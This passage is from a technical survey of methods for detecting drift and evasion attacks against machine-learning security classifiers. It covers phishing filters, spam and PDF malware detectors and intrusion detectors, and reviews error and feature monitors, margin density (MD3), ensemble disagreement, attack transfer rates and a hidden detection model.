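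All of these monitors track the overall error rate, so they work less well if phishing is rare. Sethi and Kantardzic cite a method by Wang and Abraham that tracks several rates separately, including the share of malicious samples that the model detects, but it still needs labels for enough of the malicious samples.

### Monitoring the inputs

Feature monitors avoid labels altogether. They compare recent inputs with inputs from the training period and raise an alarm when the two look different.

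A typical one, by Ditzler and Polikar, draws a histogram of each feature for both periods and measures the gap between them with the Hellinger distance. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of pages in bin $i$ before and after, the distance for one feature is

$$H = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{P_i}-\sqrt{Q_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical histograms to $\sqrt{2}$ for histograms with no overlap. If the share of pages with a login form rises from 10% to 40%, the distance for that feature is 0.36. The monitor then averages the distances over all features. If the filter has 30 features and only this one changes, the average is 0.012. A small change in every feature could easily produce a higher average, even if the filter did not use most of them.

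Monitoring features one at a time can also miss a change entirely. Suppose half of all pages have both an old domain and mostly internal links, and the other half have neither. Later, half have only the old domain and the other half have only the mostly internal links. Each property is still present on 50% of pages, so neither histogram changes, even though every page now has a combination that did not occur before. The Discriminative Drift Detector instead trains a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and signals drift if it succeeds. This can catch changes in combinations of features if the second classifier is flexible enough, but a linear one would fail in this example.

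High-dimensional data also make drift harder to detect. Some researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and least, and monitor only a few of those directions. Sethi and Kantardzic cite one paper that recommends monitoring the directions with the least variation and another that recommends those with the most.

Feature monitors can't detect real drift that leaves $P(X)$ unchanged, and they also miss most attacks in a stream where phishing is rare. If one page in a thousand is phishing and every phisher switches to a new kind of page, no histogram bin changes by more than 0.1 percentage points.

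### The same shift, harmless to one classifier and fatal to another

False alarms are the more familiar complaint about feature monitors. Sethi and Kantardzic attribute them to the monitor ignoring the classifier. They illustrate this with two classifiers trained on different views of the same data, where a single shift leaves one unaffected and makes the other fail completely.

Suppose half the pages in a stream are phishing, and phishers move to old domains, like those of the legitimate pages, but don't change their links. The earlier toy filter that checks only the age of the domain drops from 100% accuracy to 50%, while the one that checks only the links stays at 100%.

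A feature monitor gives the same reading in both cases because the incoming pages are identical, with the share of old domains up from 50% to 100%. A threshold low enough to protect the first operator causes a false alarm for the second. An error-rate monitor would distinguish the two cases, but it needs labels. Disagreement between the two filters would reveal the change without labels.

Feature monitors detect drifts that don't immediately affect performance, which Khan and Sadaoui consider an advantage. For an operator who only wants to know when to retrain, these detections are false alarms. They could still give early warning of an attacker's probing, if the probing is heavy enough to show up in the histograms.

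### EDDM on intrusion detectors under attack

Researchers have seldom run these monitors on models under attack. In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (September 2026) tried EDDM, DDM and ADWIN on five models that detect intrusions in networks of connected devices. All five learn online, updating after each record. Each had an ordinary version and an adversarially trained version, which also learned from altered copies of the records.

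A simulated attacker could query the finished models and alter records within a budget. At the largest budget, the accuracy of two ordinary ensembles fell from 99.6% to 83.4% for Leveraging Bagging and from 99.4% to 91.4% for Streaming Random Patches. The adversarially trained versions of both fell only from 99.3% to 98.5%. The weakest adversarially trained model, a single adaptive tree, ended at 93.3%.

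These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. Larger budgets did no further damage beyond a certain point, but the researchers attributed this to the simplicity of their attack rather than to any proven resilience. They also tested the models on the same records used to train them.

With adversarial training, EDDM flagged 6 drifts instead of 11 in a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree built for streams) and 7 instead of 10 in Leveraging Bagging. In two other models it flagged the same number with and without it, although the description of the plots for Streaming Random Patches gives three and two. DDM flagged more drifts with adversarial training in three of the models. Nwokoye and colleagues warn that fewer alarms don't necessarily mean better adaptation, since adversarially trained Leveraging Bagging had fewer EDDM alarms but a lower and less stable running accuracy.

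The researchers should be even more cautious about the drift counts, which appear to come from predictions on unaltered records, with the attacks tested separately afterwards. If so, the experiment measures how adversarial training affects EDDM in normal operation, not whether EDDM can detect an evasion attack. It is also unknown where the true drifts in this stream are. The researchers featured EDDM because it flagged more drifts than the other two methods, but EDDM is known to be sensitive to noise. In the ordinary ensembles, many of its alarms came early, when it had few errors to average over.

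### Changes that comparing windows cannot reveal

More data and better statistics would improve all of these monitors but would not remove every blind spot. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) proved this in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* for detectors that compare a reference window with a recent one. Such a detector misses a change if the average data distribution is the same in both windows of every pair it compares. A more sensitive test can't help because the two averages don't differ.

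The changes a detector misses depend on how it chooses its windows. If it compares two neighbouring windows that slide along the stream together, it misses any pattern that repeats exactly once per window length. If the reference window is fixed, it misses such a pattern only when the pattern's average also matches the reference's. If the reference keeps growing, the detector misses changes that ended before it started comparing, as long as the stream then stays at the average of that early period. Detectors that update only in chunks can miss anything that happens within a chunk.

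Hinder and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic streams of 1,000 samples. The statistical test almost always missed the drift where the theory predicted it would. But small changes to the detector often removed the problem. For example, a detector with a fixed reference of 100 samples missed the drift in one repeating stream, but with a reference of 150 it detected the drift in nearly every run. Combining detectors with different windows also narrows the blind spot, and detectors that look for any change inside a single window don't have it.

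The blind spot can be useful when it hides normal variation. Demand in a water network normally follows daily and weekly patterns, and a detector with one-day windows raised alarms at weekends. With one-week windows, it raised alarms mainly for the leak.

With enough data, a detector that compares labelled pages with a fixed, attack-free reference window can catch any lasting loss of accuracy in a static phishing filter. Any change that this detector is bound to miss must give every recent window the same average mix of pages and labels as the reference, so the filter's average accuracy must also stay the same. An attacker could cause a short burst of errors, but unusually easy pages in the same window would have to make up for it. The argument fails for a detector that monitors only features, because the labels can change while the features keep the same average.

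### Is drift detection ill-posed?

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) object more broadly that drift detection is ill-posed, because the drift a detector finds depends on how the data is divided into windows, and in practice nobody can check whether the underlying process really changed.

They illustrate the first point with a quantity whose mean climbs steadily from 0 to 10. Splitting the record in the middle gives two halves with means of about 2.5 and 7.5, so the apparent change is half the real one. A different split would represent the start or the end well, but not both.

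Real data streams rarely come with a record of when drift happened, so researchers often judge a detector by whether the model becomes more accurate after the retraining it triggers. But retraining on fresh data tends to improve accuracy anyway, so a detector that raised alarms at random might look good simply because it caused frequent retraining.

On 11 real or partly real data streams, Gower-Winter and colleagues compared methods that ignore drift with two simple classifiers attached to four detectors, including DDM and ADWIN. On electricity prices, a naive Bayes classifier with DDM was 82.4% accurate, and one that started afresh every 60 samples reached 86.3%. On a stream of insect data with sudden changes, the DDM version was more accurate, at 61.2% compared with 54.2%. The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice between DDM and regular restarts. Random forests retrained on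 a schedule had median ranks of 3 and 4 among all the methods, while the best simple classifier with a detector ranked 9. Khan and Sadaoui also found that, on synthetic streams with sudden drift, replacing naive Bayes with a Hoeffding tree improved the results considerably whichever DDM-style detector they used.

As Gower-Winter and colleagues note, this doesn't show that detectors are useless. The method with the best median rank, Adaptive Random Forest, has built-in drift detectors, but its accuracy fell on most of the streams when it had to update on the same schedule as the ordinary forests.

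Much of the argument is weaker if the aim is only to detect lost accuracy. An operator can't observe the process that generates web pages, but drift confirmation will show whether the filter has become less accurate. If it has, it doesn't matter whether the detector identified a "real" change of concept. Failing to flag drift that doesn't affect accuracy also no longer counts as a missed detection.

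The choice of window still matters. If accuracy falls from 98% to 88% over the latest 500 pages, the average over the latest 10,000 falls by only half a point. But the operator can choose a window sensibly without knowing the true distribution, by deciding how long they can tolerate a loss of a given size.

The only part of the objection that still holds is the comparison with scheduled retraining. If retraining every week works as well as waiting for an alarm, the monitor adds nothing. The experiments don't settle this for a phishing filter, because every method received the true label of every sample for free, and no attacker was reacting to the models. An operator who pays for labels would need to know which approach is more accurate with the same number of labels.

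## Disagreement between ensemble members as a warning without labels

In the toy example, one filter checks domain age and the other checks links. When the phishers move to old domains, the filters disagree on half the stream. The operator can see this disagreement without labels, but can't tell which filter is wrong without them.

### Measuring disagreement

Let $f_i(x_k)$ be the label that member $i$ of an ensemble gives to page $x_k$. The disagreement rate of members $i$ and $j$ over $n$ pages is

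$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_k) \ne f_j(x_k)]$$

where each term in the sum is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Mutual agreement is $1 - d_{ij}$. An ensemble of $M$ members has $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so its average disagreement is

$$D = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

The vote count is enough to calculate pairwise disagreement. If $m$ of the $M$ members classify a page as phishing, $m(M-m)$ pairs disagree about it. In an ensemble of five, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree in a 4–1 vote and 6 in a 3–2 vote. Average disagreement therefore rises as the votes get closer.

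If two members give a page different labels, at least one of them is wrong. So the number of wrong members is at least 1 on every page where they differ, and at least 0 on every other page. Averaging over all pages gives a lower bound on the sum of their error rates:

$$e_i + e_j \ge d_{ij}$$

A phishing filter has only two labels to choose from, so exactly one member is wrong when they differ. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. If $b_{ij}$ is the share of pages on which both are wrong, then

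$$e_i + e_j = d_{ij} + 2b_{ij}$$

The operator can measure $d_{ij}$ but would need labels to measure $b_{ij}$. Suppose the members disagree on 30% of pages. Their average error rate is at least 15%, which is the rate if they are never wrong together, and it reaches 85% if they are both wrong on all the other pages. If the members never disagree, their average error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so low disagreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

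Averaging the bound over all pairs shows that the members' mean error rate is at least $D/2$, but their majority vote can be much more accurate. For example, if three members take turns being wrong, one on each page, then two of the three pairs disagree on each page, but the majority is always right. An operator who sees disagreement rise therefore still needs labels to confirm that the filter as a whole has become less accurate.

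### An attack on 30% of the traffic

Suppose two ensemble members classify nearly every page correctly, and then an attack changes 30% of the traffic. If only one member misclassifies the new pages, disagreement rises by about 30 percentage points. If both do, disagreement stays flat while accuracy falls by about 30 percentage points.

Disagreement can even drop during a successful attack. If attack pages make up 30% of the stream, and the members normally disagree on 5% of pages but agree, wrongly, on every attack page, the rate for the whole stream falls to 0.7 × 5% = 3.5%. A monitor that flags only increases would miss this drop.

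When an attack fools only some members, disagreement can reveal a much smaller campaign than labelled samples can. In the earlier example, with 5,000 labelled pages, an attack had to make up about 0.6% of the stream to trigger the alarm, or 6,000 of a million daily pages. But the operator can measure disagreement on all million pages. If the members normally disagree on 5% of pages, chance alone moves the daily rate by only about 0.02 percentage points, and an attack that fools one of two members would cross a threshold of three standard deviations with about 700 pages. In practice, the normal rate would vary more than that for harmless reasons, such as a busy shopping weekend, so the operator would need a higher threshold.

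### Why attacks split members with different features

Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, recommend giving the members different features, perhaps with no overlap. They argue that a spammer is unlikely to change every feature at once, so an attack affects only the members that use the changed features.

Attackers who stop as soon as a phishing page gets through also cause disagreement. A phisher needs to fool only three of an ensemble's five members to get past a majority vote, and the resulting 3–2 split is the most disagreement possible.

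### Spam blogs from 2005 and 2006

Chinavle and colleagues tested the idea on spam blogs, which typically combine text copied from legitimate sites with advertisements or links. They hand-labelled 1,400 blogs from 2005 and 1,500 from 2006, half of them spam in each year. Two classifiers trained on the 2005 data, one using the text and the other the HTML tags, agreed on 76% of the 2005 blogs and 69.5% of the 2006 blogs.

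In the next test, the system checked agreement after every 100 blogs and retrained both classifiers if agreement had fallen below about 72.2%, which was 95% of its initial value. This kept agreement at about 79% with an average of 1.2 retrainings, compared with 14 on a fixed schedule. However, the system retrained the classifiers on the ensemble's own labels. Models that learn from the same labels tend to agree more, even if the labels are wrong, so this result alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

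The main experiment did measure accuracy. It used five classifiers, based on text, characters, outgoing links, link text and HTML tags, and tracked all ten pairs. The system called a pair weak if its agreement had fallen below 95% of the initial value. It then retrained either both members of every weak pair or only the "weakest" member, the one that appeared in the most weak pairs. The numbers of retrainings are averages over five random orderings of the 2006 blogs:

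| Members retrained | Accuracy with ensemble labels | Retrainings | Accuracy with true labels | Retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0 | 93% | 0 |
| Weakest only | 94.88% | 6.8 | 95.08% | 7 |
| All in weak pairs | 95.04% | 17.6 | 95.86% | 14.75 |
| All five, at every check | 95.14% | 65 | 96.4% | 65 |

Retraining only the weakest member gave most of the improvement with about a tenth of the work and no new labels. But the differences are small. On 1,500 blogs, the gap between 94.88% and 95.14% is about four blogs, and the gain over no retraining is fewer than 30 blogs.

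The trigger was also noisy. With 100 blogs and a normal agreement of 76%, the standard error is 4.3 points, which is larger than the 3.8-point gap between normal agreement and the threshold. About one check in five would therefore trigger retraining by chance. These false alarms hardly matter when retraining takes only computing time, but they would matter a great deal if every alarm sent 500 pages to an analyst.

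Choosing the weakest member by its disagreements works only while most members are right. If an attack fools one member of five, that member disagrees with all four others, while each of them disagrees only with it, so the system correctly picks the fooled member. If the attack fools three, each correct member disagrees with three others and each fooled member with only two. If all pairs started out at similar levels of agreement, the system will then pick a correct member as the weakest and retrain it on the majority's wrong labels.

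Chinavle and colleagues acknowledge that members can agree and still both be wrong. They reply that this becomes less likely with more members, as long as the members are diverse. (Sethi and Kantardzic describe the method as also relying on periodic checks with true labels. That would be a sensible precaution, but the 2009 paper presents the method as working without manual intervention.)

The spam was real, but the spammers of 2006 weren't reacting to these five classifiers. The two datasets also differed in source as well as year. The 2005 blogs came from a search engine that had already filtered out some spam, while the 2006 blogs came from a server that simply received notices of new posts. So the experiment tested the method on ordinary drift in spam, mixed with a change of source, not on an attack against the ensemble.

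### Evasive PDFs push the votes towards the middle

In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) tested disagreement on attacks aimed at PDFrate, a public service that looks for malware in PDF documents. PDFrate describes each document by 202 features of its structure and metadata, then passes these to a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. The score is the share of trees that vote "malicious".

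Instead of comparing pairs of trees over many documents, they measured agreement on each document separately. If $v$ is the share of trees that vote "malicious", agreement is

$$A = 2\,|v - 0.5|$$

$A$ is 1 when the trees vote unanimously and 0 when they split evenly. A document counted as "uncertain" if $A$ was below 0.5, meaning that between 25% and 75% of the trees voted "malicious".

One test started with 100 malicious documents, all of which PDFrate scored above 75%. An attack framework from another research team then disguised them using knowledge of PDFrate's features, training data and type of classifier. Afterwards, 33 scored below 25%, 62 scored between 25% and 50%, and 5 scored between 50% and 75%. A simple majority vote would have let 95 of the 100 through, but 67 of the 100 were flagged because their scores fell in the uncertain band between 25% and 75%. When the attacker lacked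 the training data, the details of the classifier or both, only 2 to 10 documents in each set of 100 scored below 25%.

The operator has to choose how wide to make the uncertain band. These figures are for a version of PDFrate trained on over 100,000 documents, against an attacker who didn't know that training set:

| Share of "malicious" votes treated as uncertain | Harmless documents flagged as uncertain | Attack documents still classed as benign |
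|---|---|---|
| 45–55% | 0.06% | 69% |
| 35–65% | 0.26% | 12% |
| 25–75% | 0.46% | 7% |
| 10–90% | 1.27% | 0% |

Close votes were rare among the harmless documents, which came from a real network, so an attack would noticeably raise the share of close votes in the whole stream. If attack documents made up 1% of the traffic, the share of documents classed as uncertain under the 25–75% band would triple, from 0.46% to about 1.4%. Smutz and Stavrou used disagreement to flag individual documents, not to detect drift.

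A second group of attacks hid malicious content inside otherwise harmless documents. A smaller version of PDFrate, trained on 10,000 documents, gave two thirds of these a score below 25%. The larger version did much better on two of the three kinds, scoring no document below 25%, but 81% of the third kind still scored that low. In the third kind, the malicious content was in a part of the file that PDFrate's feature extraction couldn't read, so every tree received the features of a harmless document, and adding more trees wouldn't have helped.

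### Different features matter more than different data

The trees in a random forest differ in both their training data and their features. To find out which matters more, Smutz and Stavrou built ensembles of 100 support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. They tested the ensembles on two sets of 100 documents that the attack framework had optimised against a single SVM.

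The ensemble flagged none of the attack documents when its members were trained on different samples of the data but with the same features. When each member was trained on all the data but with a random 10% of the features, the ensemble flagged 99 of 100 attack documents in one set and 92 in the other. This supports the argument that an attacker who evades a model trained on one set of features will often fail against a model trained on another.

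The result depended heavily on the number of features per member, though. With 12.5% of the features (about 25) instead of 10% (about 20), the ensemble flagged only 5 and 1 of the attack documents. With 5%, it caught nearly all of them but accepted only 2 of 100 harmless documents as benign. An operator would have to find the usable range by testing on known attacks, and that range might differ for the next attack. The attack also targeted a single SVM, so the test doesn't show how well the ensemble would withstand a direct attack.

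Smutz and Stavrou also tried a random forest on Android malware, leaving one malware family out of the training data at a time. On average, the forest labelled 75% of the unfamiliar family "uncertain" and 8% "malicious", while the original detector caught 51%. It also labelled about 4.5% of harmless apps "uncertain". The experiment did not test apps altered to evade the forest.

### Margin density drift detection (MD3)

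MD3, the monitor that Sethi and Kantardzic ran on the phishing stream described earlier, applies the same idea to a whole stream. It tracks margin density, the share of samples that fall in the classifier's uncertain region.

For a linear SVM, this region is the gap around the boundary. The SVM gives each page a score $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ contains the weights of the features and $b$ is a constant. The sign of the score determines the label, and a page is in the margin if

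$$|w \cdot x + b| \le 1$$

Decision trees have no such gap, so the second version of MD3 uses an ensemble whose members each get a random half of the features. A page is in the margin if the ensemble's average probabilities for "phishing" and "legitimate" differ by at most 0.5, which means the probability of phishing is between 25% and 75%. Smutz and Stavrou used the same band, but counted votes instead of averaging probabilities.

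MD3 keeps an exponentially weighted moving average $MD_t$, like the one for errors but counting pages in the margin, with $\lambda$ set to 0.002 on the phishing stream. It raises an alarm if

$$|MD_t - MD_{ref}| > \theta\,\sigma_{ref}$$

The reference values come from repeatedly training the model on four fifths of the initial labelled data and measuring margin density on the rest. The experiments used $\theta = 2$. An alarm triggers drift confirmation. MD3 reacts to falls in margin density as well as rises, because in one simulation the SVM's margin density fell by 72 points while the error rate rose by 41.

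Sethi and Kantardzic also simulated shifts of equal size towards and away from the boundary. A feature monitor gave the same reading for both. The shift towards the boundary raised the error rate by 10 points and margin density in the ensemble version by 17 points. The shift away from it was harmless and didn't change margin density. But when all the features moved at once, the error rate rose by 50 points. The feature monitor reacted, but margin density didn't change. The researchers considered such drastic changes rare in practice, though MD3 later missed simulated attacks that also avoided the uncertain region.

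For a more realistic test, they took six ordinary datasets and, halfway through each, shuffled values between some of the features in one class. When they shuffled the most informative quarter of the features, both versions of MD3 detected the change in all six datasets, with one false alarm each. When they shuffled the least informative quarter, which hardly affected accuracy, MD3 raised no alarms and the feature monitor raised 12. This is good evidence that MD3 ignores changes that are irrelevant to the classifier.

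They then turned to security data. Besides the phishing pages, these included two streams of email and one of network traffic containing intrusions. Each cell gives the average accuracy, with the labelling rate in brackets:

| Stream | Static model | Error monitor | Feature monitor | MD3 with SVM | MD3 with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5% (0%) | 90.6% (100%) | 80.7% (18.9%) | 87.3% (18.9%) | 89.2% (18.9%) |
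| SpamAssassin | 67.0% (0%) | 92.8% (100%) | 92.6% (21.9%) | 92.8% (12.6%) | 92.8% (12.6%) |
| Network intrusions | 79.6% (0%) | 90.1% (100%) | 87.2% (15.8%) | 89.4% (7.9%) | 89.9% (7.9%) |

MD3 did better here than on the phishing pages, where the feature monitor was more accurate. On the first email stream, all three label-saving monitors used the same number of labels, so MD3's advantage there came from better timing. Sethi and Kantardzic attribute the feature monitor's lower accuracy to late detection.

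Across the four security streams, the feature monitor raised 12 alarms, of which 7 were false. Each version of MD3 raised 6, of which 2 were false. The researchers describe this as a 71% reduction in false alarms, which is correct but rests on very few events. The error monitor found only five drifts, and each version of MD3 confirmed four. The streams were also recorded, so no attacker was responding to the models under test.

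### The classifier has to use many features

MD3 needs a classifier that spreads its decisions over many features, so that a change in some of them conflicts with the rest. Sethi and Kantardzic tried MD3 with a form of logistic regression designed to use as few features as possible. On the phishing stream, MD3 then detected no drift, and accuracy stayed at 86.9%, the same as the static model's. MD3 did work with an ensemble of similar models, each with its own random set of features.

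Apart from that, the choice of model made no significant difference to accuracy in their tests. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026), however, found that disagreement between decision trees that update as data arrive was often too weak or noisy to reveal drift, while small neural networks performed well. That work used a different method, in which the ensemble members first learn to differ on new data, and tested it only on ordinary drift, so it doesn't contradict the MD3 results. It suggests that operators should check how disagreement behaves in their own ensemble before relying on it.

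Using many features also delays the warning. In another simulation, the data had 15 informative features, and the researchers shifted one after another. Margin density rose when the sixth changed, and the ensemble's accuracy fell when the seventh did. The average uncertainty over all samples, which some earlier monitors track, rose as soon as the first feature changed. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such early signals a fault in those monitors, because the ensemble could cope with the change. That makes sense for ordinary drift, but a phisher who has changed one feature without success may well change another, and an operator might accept a few more false alarms to learn of an attack sooner.

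### Reacting before the error rate moves

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, also wanted earlier warnings, but their method needs labels. Their Prediction Uncertainty Index measures how much probability a single classifier gives to the wrong answers. For a sample $x_i$ with true label $y_i$, it is

$$u_i = 1 - f_{y_i}(x_i)$$

where $f_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. Suppose a filter used to give phishing pages a 95% probability of being phishing and now gives them 60%. It still labels every page correctly, so the error rate is unchanged, but the index has risen from 0.05 to 0.4.

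The detector sorts recent index values into bins, putting all misclassified samples in one bin and dividing the correctly classified ones among the others. It then splits the recent data into an older and a newer part at every possible point. For each split, it compares the two parts' bins with a chi-square test, which estimates how likely such a difference would be by chance.

Lu and colleagues prove that if the bins hold the same proportions in both parts, the error rates must also be equal. But the error rate can stay the same while the other bins change. They conclude that the index is at least as sensitive as the error rate. The first result follows almost directly from the design, because one of the bins is the error rate. It also concerns exact proportions, not a test on a limited sample. If only the error rate changes, the extra bins add noise, and the test may need more data than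 comparing error rates would.

On electricity prices, a neural network that kept learning throughout the stream reached 74.9% accuracy with the new detector and 72.3% with the best of seven older ones. The new detector came first in 17 of the 24 combinations of dataset and classifier where the classifier kept learning. But the researchers tried it with three alarm thresholds, which gave it three chances in each combination. They also judged the detectors mainly by accuracy after retraining, which can reward frequent retraining rather than good detection, as Gower-Winter and colleagues pointed out.

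All of these tests used ordinary drift, such as changes in electricity prices, flight delays or a simulated user's interests. In an evasion attack, the index would give an early warning if the attacker's first attempts lowered the filter's confidence without fooling it and someone labelled those pages in time. If the first attack pages fooled the filter, the error rate would rise at the same time as the index. An operator without labels can track only the probability of the predicted label. If the filter is 99% sure that a phishing page is legitimate, the index is 0.99, but an operator without the true label would see one of the filter's most confident predictions.

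## Attacks that fool all members at once, and the hidden detection model

Disagreement between ensemble members does not reveal an attack that fools them all. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) tests a committee of models that uses disagreement to catch attacks, and acknowledges that an attack can make the members agree confidently on a wrong answer.

How much this matters depends on how often an attack made for one member also fools the others. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, define the transfer rate from model $F$ to model $G$ as

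$$T = P\left[\,G(x^*) \ne y \;\middle|\; F(x) = G(x) = y,\; F(x^*) \ne y\,\right]$$

where $x$ is an input with true label $y$ and $x^*$ is the version altered to fool $F$. So $T$ is the share of successful attacks on $F$ that also fool $G$, counting only inputs that both models classified correctly before the change.

Suppose that attack pages make up a share $a$ of the stream, that they all fool the first member, and that the two members normally disagree on a share $d_0$ of pages. The disagreement rate then changes by

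$$a\,(1 - T - d_0)$$

With 10% attack pages and a normal disagreement rate of 5%, this gives:

| Transfer rate | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | Share of the stream that fools both members |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | +6 | 3.5% |
| 85% | +1 | 8.5% |
| 95% | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100% | −0.5 | 10% |

The first member loses about ten points of accuracy in every row. An attacker's campaign could be six times as large at a transfer rate of 85% as at 35% and raise disagreement by the same amount.

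### How often attacks transfer

Attacks vary greatly in how well they transfer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked a classifier that Gmail used to decide which malware scanner should examine a file. Google had published the model, so they had an exact copy to work on, and changing 13 bytes of a file fooled the classifier 90% of the time. They then developed a version to which attacks transfer less easily if the defender keeps a few details secret. Against this version, even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

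Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, found that some attacks on network intrusion detection systems (NIDS) transfer well even between very different kinds of model. Alatawi made eight types of attack against one neural network and tried them on fifteen detectors, including decision trees, linear models and other neural networks. The three strongest types had median success rates of 82% to 88%. Two others averaged about 50%, and the rest did worse.

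Real attackers might do less well, because Alatawi changed the feature values directly without checking whether real network traffic could have those values. An attacker with that much freedom can move a sample far from any decision boundary. Alatawi also counted every altered record that a detector classified as normal, including those it would have missed anyway. This inflates the figures a little for good detectors and a lot for poor ones.

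Alatawi then combined nine of the best detectors into ensembles. The attacks still succeeded 60% of the time against a majority vote, 55% against averaged probabilities and 52% against a model trained to combine the members' outputs. Two of the attack types reached success rates of 95% and 98% against the ensembles. However, the ensembles had little diversity, since seven members were decision trees or ensembles of trees, one was the network that the attacks were made for, and all used the same features.

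Adding members with the same weakness can make an ensemble less accurate. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested ensembles of text-message spam detectors. A majority vote of three held up well, but in larger ensembles its accuracy fell to about 20% under two kinds of text manipulation. The best defence was a rule that let a minority of members flag a message as spam. This makes sense if the attack fools most members, but the rule will also block more legitimate messages, because fewer members have to be wrong to block one.

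### Does training for diversity help?

Some training methods try to stop members from sharing weaknesses. LOTOS adds a penalty during training when two neural networks respond strongly to the same changes in the input. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that it lowered the transfer rate between members. They then measured accuracy on images altered to fool separately trained networks:

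| Training | One model | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Smoother members | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Smoother members plus diversity training | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Nine ordinary networks were barely better than one. With diversity training, going from three members to nine raised accuracy by about 13 points.

A "smoother" network is one whose output can't change much when the input changes a little. This makes a single model harder to fool, but in these experiments it also raised the transfer rate between members. The researchers give a partial explanation. If $L$ limits how fast each model's loss can change and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker can make, then

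$$|R_F(x^*) - R_G(x^*)| \le 2L\epsilon + |R_F(x) - R_G(x)|$$

where $R_F$ and $R_G$ are the two models' average losses. With a small $L$, two models that do equally well on ordinary inputs must also do about equally well on altered ones. This doesn't prove that more attacks transfer, because a small $L$ also limits the damage an attack can do to either model. The evidence for that comes from the measurements. For an operator who monitors disagreement, smoother members are a mixed blessing: fewer attacks succeed, but those that do are more likely to fool everyone and leave the signal flat.

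*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks transfer better between more similar models, and proved a version of this for linear models. (A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform a task almost equally well.) The paper measured similarity as the share of matching predictions on ordinary data, which is the same as mutual agreement. When members rarely disagree on normal traffic, an operator can more easily notice a small rise in disagreement, but those members are also the most likely to be fooled by the same attack.

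Diversity training is also far from a complete defence. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared six earlier methods of training robust ensembles, several of them designed to make members differ. The ensembles' accuracy was between 79.6% and 86.9% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but fell to between 34.7% and 47.7% under the strongest test, in which the attacker had full access to the models. The researchers' own method reached 51.8% under that test.

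These image results don't translate directly into disagreement rates for a phishing filter. With ten classes, two members can both be wrong and still disagree, for example if one labels a cat as a dog and the other labels it as a frog. A phishing filter has only two labels, so members that are both wrong always agree, and the same number of errors would give less warning.

### A second model that attackers can't test

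In 2018, Sethi and Kantardzic hid one member from the attacker instead of making all the members harder to fool. Their design, Predict-Detect, has two models that share no features. The prediction model classifies every page, and users see its answers. The detection model classifies the same pages in secret, and the operator uses it only to check how often the two models disagree.

In the toy example, legitimate pages have an old domain and mostly internal links (1, 1), and phishing pages have neither (0, 0). The prediction model might check the domain and the detection model the links. A phisher who tests the filter learns that a page on an old domain gets through. The filter accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the phisher can't learn from testing that the links matter. If the phisher leaves the links unchanged, the two models disagree on the attack pages.

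The phisher could still copy a real bank's links without knowing that they matter, but testing gives no reason to do it.

To split a real set of features, Sethi and Kantardzic first rank them by how well each one separates the two classes. They use the F-value from analysis of variance, which compares the distance between the class averages with the variation inside each class. They then assign the features alternately to the two models. With five features, the prediction model gets those ranked 1, 3 and 5, and the detection model gets 2 and 4. Alternating avoids the risk that a random split could put most of the useful features in one model. In training, each model receives a fixed default value for the features assigned to the other, so it learns to ignore them and can still accept a complete page as input.

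Dealing features alternately to the visible and hidden models has a drawback if features overlap. Suppose one feature counts the links to other sites and another gives the share of links that lead to other sites. They would probably have similar F-values and so be next to each other in the ranking, which would put one in each model. A phisher who changes the first to fool the visible model will then change the second as well, and may fool the hidden model by accident. Sethi and Kantardzic recognise that correlated features can change together and suggest grouping features before splitting them. This looks essential for a real filter, because near-duplicates are common and alternate dealing tends to separate them.

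They also argue that the design follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. They say attackers may know which features the system collects, but not how much each one matters. This argument is only partly convincing, because the "key" here is the split, which follows from a ranking that anyone with similar training data could estimate. The phishing dataset in their own tests is public. An operator could make the split harder to guess by choosing it at random from several good ones.

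### The alarm

For each page, the disagreement is 1 if the two models give different labels and 0 if they give the same one. The operator tracks a moving average of these values,

$$PD_t = \lambda\,PD_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{disagreement}_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

and raises an alarm when

$$|PD_t - PD_{ref}| > \theta\,\sigma_{ref}$$

$N$ is the chunk size, which sets how quickly old pages lose weight in the average. To get the reference values, the operator divides the training data into ten parts, trains both models on nine of them, measures disagreement on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test part. The mean of the ten results is $PD_{ref}$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma_{ref}$.

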